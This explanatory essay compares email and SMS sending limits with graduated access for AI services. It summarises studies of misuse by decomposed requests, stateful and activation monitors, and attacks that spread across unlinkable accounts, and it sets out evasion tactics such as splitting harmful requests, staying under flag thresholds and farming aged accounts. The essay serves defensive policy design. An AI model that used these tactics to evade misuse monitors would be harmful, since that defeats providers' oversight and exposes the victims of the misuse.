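Businesses use Amazon Simple Email Service (SES) to send receipts, password resets and newsletters. According to AWS's *Request production access (Moving out of the Amazon SES sandbox)*, every new account starts in a "sandbox", where it can send at most 200 messages a day and one per second, and only to addresses and domains it has verified or to Amazon's test mailbox. The restriction on recipients does more to prevent spam than the daily cap because it stops new accounts from emailing strangers, while a shop can still test its receipts.

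To leave the sandbox, a customer gives a website address and says whether it will mainly send marketing or individual messages such as receipts. It also confirms that it will email only people who asked for its messages and that it has a process for handling bounces and complaints. AWS advises applicants to state their expected volumes and explain any earlier refusal. It gives a first answer within 24 hours. Approval typically raises the limit to 50,000 emails a day, 250 times the starting limit, according to the security company Wiz in *From Compromised Keys to Phishing Campaigns*. Much of the evidence AWS uses to approve the increase comes from the customer's own statements.

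Later increases depend more on conduct. AWS's *Increasing your Amazon SES sending quotas* explains that limits may rise automatically for customers who send wanted mail, have few bounces and complaints, and regularly come close to their current limit. The last condition leaves fewer idle accounts with high limits for a thief to exploit.

A bounce is an email to an address that doesn't exist, and many bounces suggest the sender bought or guessed its list. A complaint usually means a recipient marked the email as spam. AWS's *Reputation metrics messages* gives the thresholds for both.

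| Measure | Review | Possible pause | Equivalent for 50,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounces | 5% | 10% | 2,500 and 5,000 |
| Complaints | 0.1% | 0.5% | 50 and 250 |

During a review, which AWS used to call probation, an account can keep sending while its owner fixes the problem. If the owner explains what has changed and convinces AWS, it counts only the bounces or complaints that came after the change. AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs* adds that AWS may pause an account without a review if the problem is very serious or keeps coming back.

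AWS calculates the rates over a "representative volume" of each sender's email instead of a fixed period. This is fairer to small senders, since one complaint in a period when they sent only 500 emails would put their complaint rate at 0.2%, enough for a review. But people can complain only after they receive the emails, so a phisher with a clean record could send thousands of messages before the complaint rate rises.

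Honest senders may struggle to find out what they did wrong because AWS usually describes the problem only in general terms and withholds some of the factors behind its reviews to protect its detection methods. Customers who have an account representative may get more help understanding the problem. Spending more can therefore get a customer a better explanation, but AWS's published thresholds make no exception for large customers.

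### Scores for business text messages

American phone carriers limit business texts differently. To text from an ordinary ten-digit number, a business registers its legal name and tax number, then describes each "campaign", or kind of message it will send. It can also have an outside firm vet it and score it out of 100. Telnyx's *10DLC Rate Limits & Throughput* shows how that score sets the volume of texts a business can send.

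| Vetting score | Texts per day to T-Mobile customers | Texts per minute to AT&T customers, per standard campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 75–100 | 200,000 | 4,500 |
| 50–74 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| 25–49 | 10,000 | 240 |
| 1–24 | 2,000 | 240 |

Verizon publishes no limits and filters messages by content instead. According to OpenMarket's *How Vetting Works*, an automated score costs $40 and a check by a specialist costs $95. The fee doesn't guarantee a higher limit, and a second check can lower the score.

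WMC Global's *10DLC Vetting FAQs* lists fraud cases, compliance history and consumer complaints among the factors the firm considers, so past conduct affects the score. However, Twilio's *Message throughput MPS and Trust Scores for A2P 10DLC in the US* confirms that scores do not change automatically over time. A sender that behaves badly after vetting keeps its score, though carriers can still reduce its volume or reject its campaigns. This makes the system closer to vetted access than to Amazon's gradual increases. Carriers are relying on scores for more services. Twilio (2026) announced in March that scores would also determine how fast most businesses can send picture messages.

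The texting system makes it harder to gain volume by opening more accounts. Twilio's *US A2P 10DLC* explains that T-Mobile's daily cap covers all messages a business sends under one tax number, on any messaging platform. AWS's *United States 10DLC registration* describes the cap as applying to each campaign, but Telnyx and OpenMarket agree with Twilio that a business's campaigns share it. AI companies have no such shared limit, so a customer who reaches the cap at one provider can open an account with another.

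New businesses have the most reason to complain. WMC Global acknowledges that a recently formed company may score lower because it has little history. Companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large American listed companies, start with T-Mobile's top limit of 200,000 texts a day, while most others start with 2,000. A new clinic with the 2,000 limit would need five days to tell 10,000 T-Mobile customers that a vaccination day had been cancelled.

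The process can also be slow. If every step takes as long as AWS warns it might, an American company will wait about six weeks for a working number and a foreign one more than 11 weeks. Leaving "Inc" out of the company's legal name can make registration fail. WMC Global normally decides disputes about its scores within two business days, but the original score stands in most extended disputes.

### Whether the two systems reduce abuse

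Neither AWS nor the carriers appear to have published figures on whether their limits reduced abuse overall. The evidence about Amazon's system is indirect. Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, reports that phishing through SES rose in January 2026 and stayed fairly steady through the first quarter. The attackers used access keys stolen from existing customers. Wiz also found that email abuse is one of the main ways criminals make money from leaked Amazon keys.

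One would expect this pattern if the sandbox made new accounts nearly useless to phishers. But attackers may also prefer stolen keys because the owner pays the bill, so the pattern is weak evidence that the sandbox works. It is stronger evidence that an owner's good conduct does not protect against misuse by someone who steals the account.

Carriers could test their system by publishing the number of spam reports per million texts for each range of scores. If high-scoring senders drew reports at the same rate as low-scoring ones, the score would be a poor reason to let high-scoring senders send 100 times as many texts.

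### Judging requests together

Email recipients can report spam with a button. An AI service receives few such reports, so it must judge requests itself, including those that look harmless on their own.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether looking at a user's requests together helps counter misuse. They created difficult questions about biology and cybersecurity that leading models usually refuse, then tested whether a weaker model could answer them with help from a stronger model that received only innocent-looking requests. On biology questions, this often worked about as well as asking the stronger model in ways designed to get past its refusals, and it was harder to detect.

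Each detector's score is how often it would rank a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. An existing filter scored 60% on single requests, and 76% after training on similar examples. When the trained filter was given up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests together, its score rose only to 79%. A larger model improved much more, from 71% to 86%. Analyzing requests together therefore helps most when the model is good at reasoning about them. But false alarms rose significantly for every detector when harmful requests were a small part of a user's history.

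That study assumed the provider could link all of a person's requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, drops this assumption. Its monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model examine suspicious groups. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same rate of false alarms caught 55%. The new monitor also caught attacks earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

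The improvement is useful but modest. A real service would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. At the same error rate, a service with a million harmless conversations would interrupt 14,700 of them. The 2026 paper states that this kind of monitoring does not solve the problem.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what even an ideal monitor could do if attackers used accounts that the provider could not connect. They proved that if honest customers keep recognisable accounts while attackers use new ones, the monitor can be stricter with new accounts and wrongly refuse few people. It loses this advantage if honest customers also use new accounts or if attackers can keep trying.

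Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies that could refuse at most 1% of honest requests for the same kinds of help that attackers sought, and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many honest requests. They conclude that providers need something more, such as a reliable way to link identities or a way to make each new one take time or money. Low starting limits add time, since a user must wait before a new identity becomes useful. This is a good argument for graduated access, provided that misusers can't easily get old accounts or thousands of new ones.

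### A worked example for an AI service

In this invented example, an AI company sells developer accounts with agent tools. A new account gets 1,000 requests a day and one agent in a sealed environment, which is enough to build and test a small product. After 30 days of ordinary use, the customer gets 20,000 requests a day and five agents. After 180 days and an identity check, the limits rise to 200,000 requests a day and 20 agents, and the agents can then connect to the open internet. As with Amazon's email service, the company raises limits only for customers who are using most of their current allowance.

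The company also needs something to measure in place of bounces and complaints. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for near-copies of requests the model has already refused and for rapid shifts in what a user is trying to do. The company combines these signs with an automated misuse monitor and reports from outsiders, such as a business whose network an agent has attacked.

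| Measure over an account's last 200 sessions | Review | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions the monitor flags | 20 | 40 |
| Near-copies of refused requests | 10 | 50 |
| Sudden change of purpose | Only with another warning sign | Never on this measure alone |
| Outside reports that staff confirm | 1 | 2, or 1 if serious |

The first threshold depends on how often the monitor is wrong. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. It caught 93.1% of harmful segments of agents' work when set to flag at most 5% of harmless records. For simplicity, suppose the company's monitor flags 93% of harmful sessions and 5% of harmless ones.

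An honest developer would then have about ten flagged sessions out of 200. If a single flag led to a review, almost every honest developer would face one. If it took 20 flags, only about 0.3% would, assuming the errors are independent. In practice they are not, because a security tester's ordinary work could set off the monitor every day. Testers would therefore need approval through a vetted-access programme.

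A misuser with 60 harmful sessions out of 200 would have about 63 flags, well past the point at which the company pauses the account. One with ten harmful sessions would average about 19 flags and would escape review more often than not. Because the thresholds often miss occasional misuse, the company should act on a single clear case of the most serious harms, as AWS can when an email problem is very serious.

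During a review, the account drops to its starting limits but keeps working. A staff member tells the customer which measure crossed its threshold and decides within two working days. If the customer has a good explanation, the company restores the old limits and counts only later sessions. If not, the customer can appeal to someone else. Reviewers do not see how much the customer spends, which should help prevent the leniency that Meta showed its biggest advertisers.

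The company has to be careful about how much it explains, because attackers in Sun and colleagues' experiments improved a great deal just by learning which requests the service had blocked. By naming the measure, the company can tell an honest customer roughly what went wrong without identifying every request that set off the monitor. It could show the actual requests to customers who have passed an identity check, since they would find it harder to return under a new name.

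### Misuse that nobody reports

People usually know when they have received an unwanted email. If a model helps someone write a convincing scam, the user is satisfied and the victim doesn't know which model wrote it, so the AI company's misuse figures depend heavily on its own monitor. An email complaint rate combines many people's judgements, whereas a monitor can make the same mistake about every customer in the same line of work.

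A misuser can also behave well until the limits go up. Spammers can do this too, but they need to send many messages, and complaints arrive while they are still sending. Someone who needs to break into only one company may finish before any of the rates being monitored change. The AI company could raise limits in small steps and watch closely after each one for a change of purpose. This would catch some of these misusers, but it would also flag startups that had changed their product for legitimate reasons.

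Waiting does hinder misusers, but downloadable models are only six to seven months behind those on sale at cyber tasks. An attacker who behaves well for 180 days to get open network access could almost as easily wait for a downloadable model as good as the one on sale at the start. A state-backed group can also keep a supply of old accounts ready for each new model.

### Aged accounts

When good conduct brings higher limits, an account with a good record is worth money. A seller could open accounts, use them innocently for months and then sell them. Suppose it costs $5 a month to keep an account looking active. Six months would cost $30, and paying someone to pass the identity check would add $50 to $60, for a total of $80 to $90. That would deter most resellers of farmed credit but not an extortionist.

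Someone who steals an aged account doesn't have to build up a good record. To limit the damage, the provider can lower an account's limits when several things change at once, such as the device, the country and the kind of work. It can also let unused limits lapse, so that an account its owner forgot about two years ago is worth little to a thief. Lapsing limits would be a nuisance for seasonal businesses. A tax preparation company, for example, might have to earn its limits again every spring unless the provider allowed for its yearly pattern.

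### Stored requests and slow starts

A provider can calculate bounce and complaint rates without reading the emails, but it has to keep some AI requests to judge them together. The 2025 detector needed at most 30 requests per user, even for users who had made 400. Those are the most suspicious-looking requests, though, and they could include some of the most private, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses. The 2026 monitor is more intrusive in another way, because it compares each customer's work with that of strangers.

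Keeping less data can sometimes make a monitor more accurate. Brown and colleagues had testers attack the 2026 monitor and found that ambiguous examples could stay in its memory too long and cause false alarms. The AI company in the worked example could delete the text of flagged requests after 90 days. The flags should then expire too, since a customer can't effectively appeal a flag if nobody can read the request behind it. But a misuser who waited 90 days would also get a clean record.

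For a new firm, the main drawback is the wait. A startup limited to 1,000 requests a day can't serve 5,000 customers on launch day, while an older competitor already has the capacity. The provider could let new customers request a higher limit, as AWS does, and in return ask for an identity check or a deposit they would lose if they misused the service. Someone planning misuse might also get through with a convincing website. The faster route should therefore raise only the number of requests, and unrestricted network access should be reserved for customers with a longer record. Most startups could launch on those terms, but one whose product depends on agents that browse the web would still have to wait or apply for vetted access.
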